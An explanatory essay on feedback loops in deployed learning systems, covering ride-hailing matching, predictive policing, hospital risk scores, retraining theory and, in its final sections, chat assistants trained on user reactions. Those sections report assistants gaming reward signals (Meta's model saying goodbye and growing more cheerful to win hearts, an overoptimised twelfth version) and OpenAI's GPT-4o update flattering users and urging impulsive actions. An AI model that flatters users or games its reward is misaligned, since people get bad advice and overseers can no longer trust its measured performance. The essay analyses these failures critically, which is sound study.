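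In practice, Lyft's program updates its estimates when it makes the match, using the expected fare and destination rather than the completed ride. Engineers at the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi made a similar choice. Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* that waiting for the real outcome would require a fast and reliable report on every trip, so DiDi's program uses an estimate of the chance that the trip will be completed. If that estimate is too high for some kinds of trip, the program learns from fares that nobody paid.

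The fare is also an imperfect measure of what a ride is worth. If a shortage raises the price of a trip from $20 to $40, the reward doubles, although the rider makes the same journey. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues treat raw prices as noisy because pricing algorithms and marketing offers keep changing them, so their program learns from a rolling average.

Uber, like Lyft, also records drivers' idle periods, with a reward of zero, because data on completed rides doesn't include the time drivers spend waiting. Lyft's reward omits other factors, such as the driver's fuel, the traffic a ride adds, and whether the rider would otherwise have taken a bus. The formula also gives less weight to trips that end in low-value areas, so riders going there could wait longer even as company-wide averages improve.

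Lyft's evaluation partly addresses this. Its experiment checked cancellations and ratings, which the program was not directly rewarded for improving, and compared whole markets with and without the new method. This comes much closer to measuring real success than counting rides would. But tests run in blocks of a few hours cannot show whether riders or drivers leave months later. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Beyond A/B Testing* (2026), a third-party summary of a Lyft engineering post, the company now estimates long-term effects in two steps. Switchbacks measure how a policy changes the number of bad experiences, and separate experiments on individual users measure the effects of those experiences.

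### The reply to safety objections

One objection to continual learning is that engineers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before release and learn how it fails, whereas a system that keeps changing may stop behaving as it did in testing. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy is also unsafe because the world changes around it. Either its performance degrades, possibly in dangerous ways, or people have to intervene, which has its own risks. They point to research on safe reinforcement learning, including work that trains agents to act cautiously in unfamiliar situations, and suggest that continual learners could adapt to new safety rules without being rebuilt.

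Lyft's experience supports part of this reply. In Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a “Win-Win-Win”* (2023), co-author Sébastien Martin recalls that Lyft tried to adjust its old matching algorithm when Covid hit and found it much harder than expected.

But the reply deals with systems that fail to adapt. A system that adapts well to the wrong reward is a harder problem, and in the hypothetical factory, faster learning would only do more harm. Behdin and colleagues cite a paper on reward gaming among their safety references but don't discuss the problem. Other researchers would avoid it by not training on outcomes at all.

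Their practical advice, which is more useful here, is to monitor safety constraints as well as performance and to keep a fallback policy ready. Uber does part of this. It compares its value estimates with what drivers went on to earn, and its matching system automatically relies less on the estimates when they become inaccurate. This protects against inaccurate earnings forecasts, but it would not reveal if earnings were the wrong thing to forecast.

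Martin claims that "there is literally no downside" to Lyft's system, but a month of data on a few measures can't establish that. He also describes a drawback within the company. If Lyft's pricing team runs an experiment while the matching program is changing its own behaviour, the team may be unable to tell whether the experiment or the program caused the result.

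## Police patrols and hospital risk scores: learning from outcomes the prediction changed

Lyft's riders request cars without knowing what the matching program expects, so much of the program's data would exist without it. Crime forecasts and hospital risk scores have more influence over their own data, and these performative effects distort the record in opposite directions. Police send officers to a street because of a forecast, and the officers record offences that might otherwise have gone unrecorded, which can make the forecast look right. A warning about a patient prompts treatment that may prevent the predicted event, so the warning can look wrong.

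### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac used drug offences in Oakland, California, to test a crime-forecasting algorithm from PredPol, one of the largest US vendors of such forecasts. The algorithm borrows from earthquake models. Each recorded crime raises the predicted rate in its area, as a tremor raises the chance of aftershocks, and the effect then fades.

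To check the forecasts against an estimate of drug use that did not come from the police, Lum and Isaac combined a synthetic population, matched to Oakland's demographics, with a 2011 national health survey. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times more common in two largely non-white, low-income areas than elsewhere. They ran the algorithm on police records for each day of 2011 and found that it would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about equal in the two groups.

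This first result involves no feedback loop, because the algorithm only reproduced a bias that was already in the records. Lum and Isaac therefore ran a second simulation in which police recorded 20% more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them, and those crimes entered the next day's data. The predicted crime rate in targeted areas rose further and further above the rate elsewhere. The simulation shows that the algorithm doesn't correct for such an effect, but because the 20% was an assumption, it doesn't show how strong the effect is in a real city.

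PredPol replied that it did not forecast drug crimes. In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, the company explained that police can enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods. That is a fair objection to treating the Oakland study as a test of PredPol's service, but by giving this reason for leaving out drug crime, the company also concedes that the records depend on where officers look.

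### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the problem as drawing balls from an urn. A city has one police officer and two areas, A and B, and the urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, labelled with its area. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, returns it and patrols that area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball with the same label goes into the urn.

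Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate and start with one ball each. The first few days might go like this:

| Day | Balls for A and B | Chance of patrolling A | Area drawn | Crime found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 50% | A | Yes |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 67% | A | Yes |
| 3 | 3 and 1 | 75% | A | No |
| 4 | 3 and 1 | 75% | B | Yes |
| 5 | 3 and 2 | 60% | A | Yes |
| 6 | 4 and 2 | 67% | | |

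By day 6 the officer is twice as likely to patrol A, although the areas are identical. The split does not tend to return to 50%, because new records arrive in proportion to patrols and so, on average, match the split already in the urn. Each new ball also changes the split less as the urn fills. Once the urn holds 600 balls, one more changes the split by less than 0.2 percentage points, so an imbalance that arose by chance early on becomes permanent.

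If the urn starts with *a* balls for A and *b* for B, A's long-run share is a random draw from the Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution. If each starts with one ball, every split is equally likely. Ensign and colleagues took their starting numbers from Oakland's records, with 609 incidents for the most-recorded region and 379 for the next. Even if those two regions had identical crime rates, the first would receive about 62% of patrols indefinitely, give or take three percentage points.

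The outcome is more extreme if the crime rates differ. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, B's share of the patrols tends to 100%. When the urn is evenly split, 52.4% of new balls are for B, which is B's true share of the crime. But once B holds 52.4% of the balls, it gets more patrols as well as more crime per patrol, so 54.8% of the next balls are for B. When B holds 90%, 90.8% of the next balls are for B. B's share keeps rising because its share of new balls is always higher than its share of the urn.

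The theorem gives no timescale for this, and with such similar rates it takes extremely long. On the average path, if A's count has grown k-fold, B's has grown k^1.1-fold. Starting from 50 balls each, B reaches a 60% share when the urn holds about 7,200 balls, and a 90% share only after more than a trillion recorded crimes. For areas this similar, the practical danger is that early chance differences in recorded crime become permanent.

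The loop acts faster when the regions differ more. For the two Oakland regions, Ensign and colleagues used estimated drug incidents of 3.69 and 2.82 a day, so the first should receive 56.7% of patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share went to 100%. These simulations also gave each ball in the urn a 1% chance of disappearing after every round, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. They report similar results without this feature, but forgetting should speed up the loop, because the neglected area's old records vanish and few new ones replace them. This is a problem because discounting old results is the usual way to correct stale weights.

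Crime reports from residents help reduce the bias, because they enter the record wherever the officer is. If these reports and the crimes that officers discover have equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula puts the first region's share at about 60%, only three points too high. This assumes that residents report crimes at the true rate everywhere, but Lum and Isaac point out that willingness to call the police varies with a community's trust in them.

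### Correcting the update

Ensign and colleagues' correction discards more of the records from areas that the officer was more likely to patrol. Suppose areas A and B have equal crime rates, and the officer goes to A 90% of the time and B 10%. A then produces nine records for every one from B. If the system drops 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, the two areas contribute equally. In the urn model, the officer draws a second ball after finding a crime, and adds a ball for the area just patrolled only if the second ball represents the other area.

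EXP3, the algorithm for choosing among advisers, does much the same when it divides each gain by the probability of picking that adviser. Ensign and colleagues note that weighting records this way would also work here, and that survey statisticians have used the method since 1952. Dropping records wastes more data, discarding 82% of the crimes found in the 90:10 example. But dropping them has a practical advantage, because a police department can filter the data going into commercial software without seeing or changing the software.

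The filter was tested on the PredPol algorithm in 300 simulated runs of one year each. Without it, the algorithm's forecasts fluctuated wildly from run to run and did not settle at the right ratio. With it, they still fluctuated, but around the right ratio.

The correction can only adjust for how often officers visit an area. If they look harder for offences in one neighbourhood than in another, the records will be wrong even when visits are equal. The filter also can't recover data from areas that officers never visit, so it works only if they keep visiting every area. Ensign and colleagues chose to make patrols proportional to crime. Sending patrols where they would prevent the most crime would require different data.

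### What the Los Angeles trial tested

The best evidence from real patrols is a randomised trial that ran in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department from November 2011 to January 2013. Every day, officers received a map of 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The trial randomised whether the boxes came from the algorithm that Lum and Isaac later tested or from one of the department's analysts, and officers did not know which.

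Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared arrests on analyst days and algorithm days and found no significant difference in the ethnic mix. In the Southwest division, for example, Black people made up 66% of arrests on analyst days and 67% on algorithm days. Total arrests in each division also barely changed.

Across the three divisions, police made nearly twice as many arrests inside the boxes on algorithm days as on analyst days (326 compared with 169). But the algorithm's boxes also had about twice as many reported crimes, and arrests per crime were similar or lower. In Southwest's boxes, the Black share of arrests was 70% on analyst days and 76% on algorithm days. The test across all three divisions found no significant difference, but it could easily have missed a real difference of that size because there were only 102 arrests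 in Southwest's analyst boxes.

The trial compared software with human analysts, so it would not reveal a bias that both shared. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not show whether the arrests were biased, and they had no data on stops or searches. Two of the three researchers are co-founders and directors of PredPol, as they disclose in the published version of their paper.

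The trial was also badly suited to detecting a feedback loop. The two methods alternated at random within the same division, so crimes recorded on an algorithm day could influence the next day's analyst map. A loop that built up over months would have affected both kinds of day. Detecting one would require keeping whole divisions on one method for a long time, for the same reason Lyft needed long blocks in its switchback experiment.

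The Oakland and Los Angeles results are compatible because they concern different outcome data. Police find most drug offences by looking for them, whereas the Los Angeles forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report. Brantingham and colleagues say that "pessimism may be warranted" if forecasts rely on arrests or on crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue.

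Reported crime is also a flawed outcome to learn from, because patrols may prevent it. In the trial, at an average level of patrolling, reported crime fell by 7.4% on algorithm days and 3.5% on analyst days, although the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. If patrols deter burglars, the next forecast will be based on fewer burglaries in the places that officers protected, and officers may be sent elsewhere as a result.

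### When treatment prevents the predicted event

Hospitals face this second problem in a stronger form. Suppose a hospital has 200 patients, 100 of whom have a warning sign. With ordinary care, 60 patients with the sign die and 20 without it die. A model flags everyone with the sign, and the hospital may respond in different ways. The numbers are invented:

| Response to the warning | Deaths among the 100 with the sign | Deaths among the 100 without it | AUROC |
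|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |
| Extra treatment | 20 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Treatment withdrawn as futile | 90 | 20 | 0.85 |

AUROC is a common measure of how well a model ranks patients. It is the probability that a patient who died had a higher risk score than one who survived, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

In this example, the measure makes the model that saves 40 lives look worthless and the one that causes 30 deaths look improved. If the hospital retrains the model after providing extra treatment, the new model learns that the warning sign is harmless. If doctors then stop the extra treatment, 60 of the next 100 patients with the sign will die.

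A model can learn from outcomes that people's decisions have changed even before anyone uses it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes pneumonia data in which patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Doctors considered asthma dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment lowered their risk. The pattern was real, but a hospital that used it to decide who could safely go home would have denied patients with asthma the care that lowered their risk.

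In one of Fybish and Susnjak's running examples, a high predicted chance of death leads doctors to stop life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) that a model can harm patients in this way and still rank them well by risk after deployment.

Checking calibration would give some protection. If the model predicts 60 deaths and 90 patients die, the hospital has reason to investigate. But retraining removes the discrepancy, because the new model correctly predicts 90 deaths.

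### Simulated retraining in intensive care

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) tested how much damage this might do. It used records from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems, divided into ten consecutive periods. In one experiment, a model learned from one period's records to predict deaths in intensive care, then made predictions for the next period. For a chosen share of its correct warnings, the simulation assumed that treatment had saved the patient and changed the recorded death to a survival. The model then retrained on the altered records.

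Even when only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, one retraining reduced the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74, compared with a run in which nobody acted on the model. With the alarm threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, false alarms rose from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as one would expect if they had learned that some warning signs were harmless.

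These figures probably overstate the effect of prevented deaths, because the runs also included deaths from neglect. Vaid and colleagues assumed that doctors would pay less attention to patients the model classed as safe, so they changed 1% of the correctly cleared survivors to deaths. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would otherwise die. The model correctly flags 90 of them, and treatment saves four or five. It also correctly clears 396 of the 900 survivors, and about four of those die from neglect. These four are among the patients who look safest, so catching them requires a much lower alarm threshold.

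With no intervention, the average share of correctly cleared survivors was 60%. It was 48% when deaths were prevented after 5% of correct warnings, and 41% when they were prevented after half. Most of the damage was therefore already present at the lowest rate of prevention, which is consistent with the fixed amount of neglect causing much of it.

Vaid and colleagues tried adding a field that recorded whether anyone had acted on a prediction, and tried removing the patients whose predictions had been acted on. Neither remedy fully restored performance. Removing patients also makes the feedback selective, because those removed are the ones the model had flagged as high-risk.

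One model can also distort the data used to train another. In a second experiment, a model's warnings of acute kidney injury prevented some deaths from the condition, and a new model then learned from the resulting records to predict death. When half of the warnings worked, 185 of the 1,074 deaths disappeared from the training data. The new model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but a measure that gives more weight to identifying the few patients who die fell from 0.23 to 0.16.

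Scotland's health service uses a score called SPARRA to predict emergency hospital admissions. Family doctors could already see scores from the third version while researchers were developing the fourth. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes performative effects, in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts, as a practical difficulty because doctors may already be acting on the older scores.

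Retraining can still improve medical models. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that used emergency triage data to predict which patients a hospital would admit. From 2018 to 2023, the model had an average AUROC of 0.875 when left fixed and 0.893 when retrained every six months. Most of the fixed model's deterioration came between 2020 and 2022. The simulation used past admissions, which the predictions could not influence, so retraining only had to adjust to changes the model had not caused.

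Trials that could measure how a deployed model affects patients are scarce. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* counts only a handful that randomised groups of patients or introduced a system in randomised stages. It also cites reviews in which many AI early-warning systems did not affect mortality and some may have prolonged stays in intensive care. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* notes that a trial usually takes at least a year, by which time the model may be out of date.

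### Performative stability and performative optimality

Perdomo and colleagues introduced the standard vocabulary for this problem in 2020. Write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise when people use the model with those settings. The model's *performative risk* is its average error on that data:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ measures the error on a single case z. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, with every alternative judged on the data that the alternative would itself produce. A model is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest error on the data that it has produced, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

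A stable model is not necessarily optimal, and even an optimal model may benefit no one. Suppose the invented hospital withdraws treatment from patients with the warning sign only if the model puts their risk at 80% or more. If one model predicts 60%, these patients are treated and 60% die. If another predicts 90%, they are not treated and 90% die. Both models are performatively stable because each correctly predicts the death rate that follows from its use.

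Only the 90% prediction is performatively optimal. When a model correctly predicts a probability p, its average squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for the 60% prediction and 0.09 for the 90% one. The error is lower at 90% because deaths are easier to predict when nearly everyone dies. A hospital that searched for the model with the lowest performative risk would therefore choose the one that results in 30 more deaths per hundred patients.

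### Hardt's retraining rule

Retraining repeatedly fits a new model to the data that the last one produced, rather than searching for the performatively optimal model. Earlier theory showed that this process converges if the model's influence on the data is small. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) examines what happens when that influence is large.

In the basic version, the average outcome is a *stable signal*, which does not depend on the model, plus β times the current prediction. A positive β means that higher predictions raise the outcome, and a negative one means that they lower it. If the model minimises squared error, retraining gives

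next prediction = (stable signal + β × current prediction) / (1 + δ),

where δ is a penalty that the operators can add to discourage large predictions. With δ = 0, the next prediction is simply the average outcome that followed the current one. With a stable signal of 10 and a starting prediction of 0, retraining gives:

| Retraining | β = 0.5 | β = −0.5 | β = −1 | β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
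| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 47.5 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 6.3 | 0 | 81.3 |
| Settles at | 20 | 6.7 | never | never |

Each retraining multiplies the prediction's distance from its resting point by β/(1 + δ). Predictions therefore converge from any starting point if the absolute value of β is less than 1 + δ. The resting point is the stable signal divided by (1 + δ − β).

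Negative values of β describe the hospital. Suppose a group of patients has a 10% risk without extra care, and each percentage point of predicted risk prompts enough treatment to remove half a point of real risk (β = −0.5). The prediction settles at 6.7%, which is accurate as long as doctors keep responding in the same way. If they mistake it for the risk without extra care, they will underestimate that risk by a third. If treatment instead removes a full point of real risk for each point predicted (β = −1), the model's predictions alternate forever between high and low.

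### How far the result is reassuring

Hardt shows that the penalty can stabilise predictions under any amount of positive feedback. With β = 1.5 and no penalty, predictions grow without limit, but with δ = 1 they settle at 20. The penalty also makes the predictions inaccurate, because a prediction of 20 now produces an outcome of 40. If β is the same for every case, though, all the predictions are wrong by the same factor, so their ranking is correct. Hardt gives the example of clicks that depend 90% on where a platform displays an item and 10% on its quality, and concludes that repeated retraining will eventually settle on quality.

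How quickly the error shrinks depends on how often the model is retrained. With β = 0.9 and no penalty, each retraining removes a tenth of the remaining error, so it takes 22 rounds to remove 90% of the initial error. That would take about three weeks on a platform that retrains daily, but more than two decades at a hospital that retrains once a year.

The ranking is reliable only if the model influences every case equally. Suppose one neighbourhood has a stable signal of 10 offences a week and another has 12. Officers in the first respond more strongly to the forecast (β = 0.5) than officers in the second (β = 0.2). The forecasts settle at 10/0.5 = 20 and 12/0.8 = 15, so the neighbourhood with less crime ranks higher. Both forecasts match the recorded crime exactly, and further retraining will not change them.

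Treatment can also reverse a ranking. Patients with an untreated risk of 12% and a treatable illness (β = −0.5) settle at a risk of 8%, and so rank below patients at 10% whom doctors cannot help. Hardt shows that retraining still converges when influence is unequal, but acknowledges that the result may no longer point in the direction of the stable signal.

A penalty can sometimes restore the correct order. In the policing example, the two forecasts are equal at δ = 1, and the second neighbourhood correctly ranks higher when δ is larger. But the operators can't tell how large a penalty they need without knowing how strongly each neighbourhood responds.

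Hardt's formulas can be used to separate the model's influence, β, from the stable signal. In the first neighbourhood, successive forecasts of 0, 10 and 15 rise by 10 and then by 5. With no penalty, dividing the second rise by the first gives β = 0.5, and the stable signal of 10 follows. This works only if nothing else changes between retrainings. If crime rises for an outside reason, the estimate of β will wrongly include that rise. Randomising some of the predictions would be a safer way to measure the model's influence.

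The urn model violates the condition on which Hardt's reassuring result depends, so the two do not conflict. When the record contains only crimes that officers discover, an area with no patrols produces no records, so the stable signal is zero. The model's influence is also unequal, because each patrol finds more crime in one area than in the other. Reports from residents supply a stable signal, which is why the first Oakland region settles at 60% of patrols instead of 100%. That is still above the correct 56.7%, because the influence remains unequal.

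Hardt also assumes that every kind of case stays in the data, however rarely it appears. Selective feedback breaks this assumption. In Valdrighi and colleagues' lending example, all the refused applicants would have repaid, so a stable signal existed, but the lender never observed it.

Hospitals are better placed than the lender because they usually observe what happens to patients a model rates as low-risk. They are less likely to know which treatments a prediction prompted, and without that information they cannot separate the prediction's effect from the patient's underlying risk. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking the people affected by predictions.

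## Chat assistants trained on users' reactions at Meta and OpenAI

Developers of chat assistants rarely learn how the assistants' advice turned out. If someone asks how to patch up a quarrel with a sister, reads the answer and closes the app, the developer has no record of whether the two made up. The developer does see the user's immediate reaction, such as a heart, a thumbs-up or another message. Meta and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, have each trained assistants on these reactions, and each has published an account of the problems that followed.

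### How Meta turned hearts into a reward

Developers usually train an assistant on the judgements of paid annotators, who compare pairs of answers. A second network, called a *reward model*, learns to predict which answer the annotators will prefer. Developers then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators following written guidelines may not want what ordinary users want. Working at Meta, they added a reward model that learned from people using the Meta AI chatbot.

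Users can press and hold on a chatbot's message to leave a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because their meaning is clear and partly because users who left more of them were more likely to come back. If the share of messages a new user hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds. But people who already like the chatbot may both leave hearts and come back, so this doesn't show that training an assistant to collect hearts will keep its users longer.

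The reward model was trained on a million messages, each with up to ten turns of the conversation before it. Messages with a heart were labelled 1 and the rest 0. Hearted messages made up 10% of the data, about a hundred times their natural share. At the natural share, a model could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting a heart. The reward model was a small version of Llama 3, Meta's language model, with a new final layer that gives the probability of a heart.

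An answer in this data may be labelled 0 because it was bad, because it was good but the reader didn't bother to react, or because it was a justified refusal, which people seldom give a heart. The reward model did give some valid refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried filtering such cases out, found that this barely helped, and relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

They then trained a larger Llama 3 model on three rewards at once. Helpfulness, as judged by annotators, had a weight of 0.7, safety had 0.3, and hearts had 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which produced three versions of the assistant. Each reward had its own prompts and reward model. The assistant wrote four answers to a prompt, the matching reward model scored them, and the update made answers like the highest-scoring one more likely. A penalty kept the assistant from drifting too far from the original model. The weights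 therefore controlled how much each set of prompts counted in training, but answers to the heart prompts were not scored for helpfulness.

### The live comparison

Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts:

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,100 | about 1,280 |
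| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to safety-test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is clearly not due to chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain, because its margin of error runs from about 1% to 19%. The true margins are probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, whereas Meta randomised users and one user can give many hearts.

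Han and colleagues report the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero, so the differences in score are more informative. Such reward models calculate the chance that annotators prefer one answer to another as 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in score. If every answer differed by the average amount, annotators would prefer the version with no weight on hearts to the version with a weight of 0.1 about 52% of the time, and to the version with a weight of 0.3 about 56% of the time. The loss is modest for any single answer, but it affects everything the assistant is used for.

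### Why the assistant kept saying goodbye

The most heavily optimised version said goodbye when a user typed gibberish, and again when the user typed more. Han and colleagues also give an example in which a user says hello and the high-scoring reply thanks them for the chat and wishes them a wonderful day. Both versions trained on heart reactions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

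Users tend to leave a heart reaction as they end a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The reward model learned this association correctly, much as the pneumonia model learned that patients with asthma had a low death rate. Training then rewarded farewells as though they caused the hearts.

The farewells account for little of the gain, though. If a "bye" really does double a message's chance of a heart, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the number of hearts, and Meta measured a 28% increase. Most of the rest seems to have come from a warmer tone. Responses became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

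It's harder to say whether that warmth was reward hacking, because a lonely person may be better off with a kinder reply. But the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so nothing in the heart reward stopped answers from becoming less true as they became warmer. A repeated "bye" is easy to count, but Han and colleagues found the change of tone partly by reading responses, a method they concede doesn't scale.

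Han and colleagues had tested the reward model beforehand on ten earlier versions of the assistant, none of them directly optimised for hearts. Its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when each version went live. They conclude that hearts are "a solid proxy for user satisfaction", but the correlation shows only that the reward model predicts hearts. It continued to do so for the versions trained on its scores. The average score rose by 18% and 33% and hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%, and the differences between the two rises are within the margins of error. The helpfulness score, however, fell. Their practical advice is sounder. They recommend using the heart score to vet new versions only alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety, because on its own it would give too much weight to a positive tone.

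For training, they suggest counting hearts only when an answer scores well on helpfulness. The assistant would then not be rewarded for saying goodbye to someone who had just arrived, though it could still say it to someone who was leaving. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of user behaviour over several lengths of time and letting developers count each prediction for or against an answer. In Meta's case, such a model might have shown that farewells attracted hearts but made a further message less likely.

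### A second Meta team and its twelfth version

Another group at Meta was more sceptical of training directly on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators. The group also built models to predict whether a user would leave a heart or a thumbs-up, or continue the conversation within ten minutes, but found these predictions unsuitable as a direct training reward.

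One of their reasons is that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, which is the pattern behind the farewells at Meta AI. Users also tend to skip the thumbs-up when the assistant asks a clarifying question and give it for the final answer, so the reward favours long answers over finding out what the person meant. Reactions are also more positive in some uses than in others, so a reward model can score well by recognising the type of conversation, such as a romantic role-play, instead of judging the reply.

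Nie and colleagues kept two of the predictions, for continuing and for thumbs-up, in a smaller role, where they help to rank the candidate answers that the model writes for its next round of training data. This still favours answers that please users, but it gives the model less opportunity to find answers that the predictor overrates.

Using annotators' preferences did not prevent the same problem. During development of the twelfth version, training optimised too heavily for the main reward model's scores. On prompts from user traffic, the reward models scored this version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was 43.7%. In a week-long live test, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

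A smaller experiment suggests that correcting the scoring isn't always enough either. Nie and colleagues deleted every emoji from answers before the reward model scored them, so adding emojis could not raise the reward. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the conversation histories used as prompts, whose style the chat model copies. Those histories include text that earlier versions of the model wrote, so a style can pass from one version to the next without earning any reward.

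The live test revealed the twelfth version's failure because it measured how much people used the characters, which the reward model no longer predicted well. But engagement was also the team's goal, and a week of engagement data can't show whether the people who keep using a version are better off.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them regardless of the merits of what they said. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

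OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A second, longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. OpenAI scores the model's answers with several weighted reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data.

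According to OpenAI, these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Changing the weights on different rewards can suddenly reverse what training encourages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward takes 2 points off a flattering answer and the thumbs reward adds 3. If the thumbs reward counts at half weight, flattery loses half a point overall, so training discourages it. At full weight, flattery gains a point, so training encourages it wherever these scores apply.

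OpenAI called its account of the cause an "early assessment". It said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that in combination they "may have played a part" in the shift. It thought the thumbs data had "likely" amplified it. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a firmer account. It reports that OpenAI's teams found "the culprit", which was giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI has not published the weights or a version of the update trained without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change that signal caused.

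### Testing on the signal that did the training

Before the launch, OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It then gave the update to a small number of users in an *A/B test*, a live comparison between randomly chosen groups. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had tried several candidate versions this way and that one, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

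Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to flatter and to prolong the conversation. OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a sycophancy test that could have confirmed or refuted these concerns, although its rival Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI gave more weight to the good figures than to a few people's impressions.

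The launch A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. One of the new training rewards was also based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test partly measured what the model had been trained to improve.

An invented example shows how little such a test can reveal. Users show an assistant 100 business plans, 40 good and 60 bad. An honest version praises the good plans and criticises the bad ones, while a flattering version praises them all. Users give a thumbs-up to 20% of the praise and 5% of the criticism, so the honest version gets 8 + 3 = 11 thumbs-ups and the flattering version gets 20. Training on thumbs-ups therefore favours the flattering version, and an A/B test that counts them would show an improvement of over 80%, even though that version gave 60 users bad advice.

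Testing the two versions on a million plans instead of 100 would give the same answer with more confidence. Random assignment proves that the new version caused the extra approval, but it can't separate approval of good advice from approval of flattery, because the scoring rule combines them. Keeping the test users out of the training data doesn't help either, because they like praise for the same reasons as the users in it. Han and colleagues found the drawbacks at Meta AI because they also had a helpfulness score from a different source. Similarly, Lyft had checked its matching program against cancellations, which the program was not directly rewarded for reducing.

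The testers gave OpenAI a separate source of evidence, and the company later called its decision to overrule them "the wrong call". That judgement is easier to make afterwards. "Slightly off" is a vague complaint, some testers were more worried about tone than about sycophancy, and a company that let every such remark block a release would lose good updates too. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even if it can't measure them exactly and the A/B tests look good.

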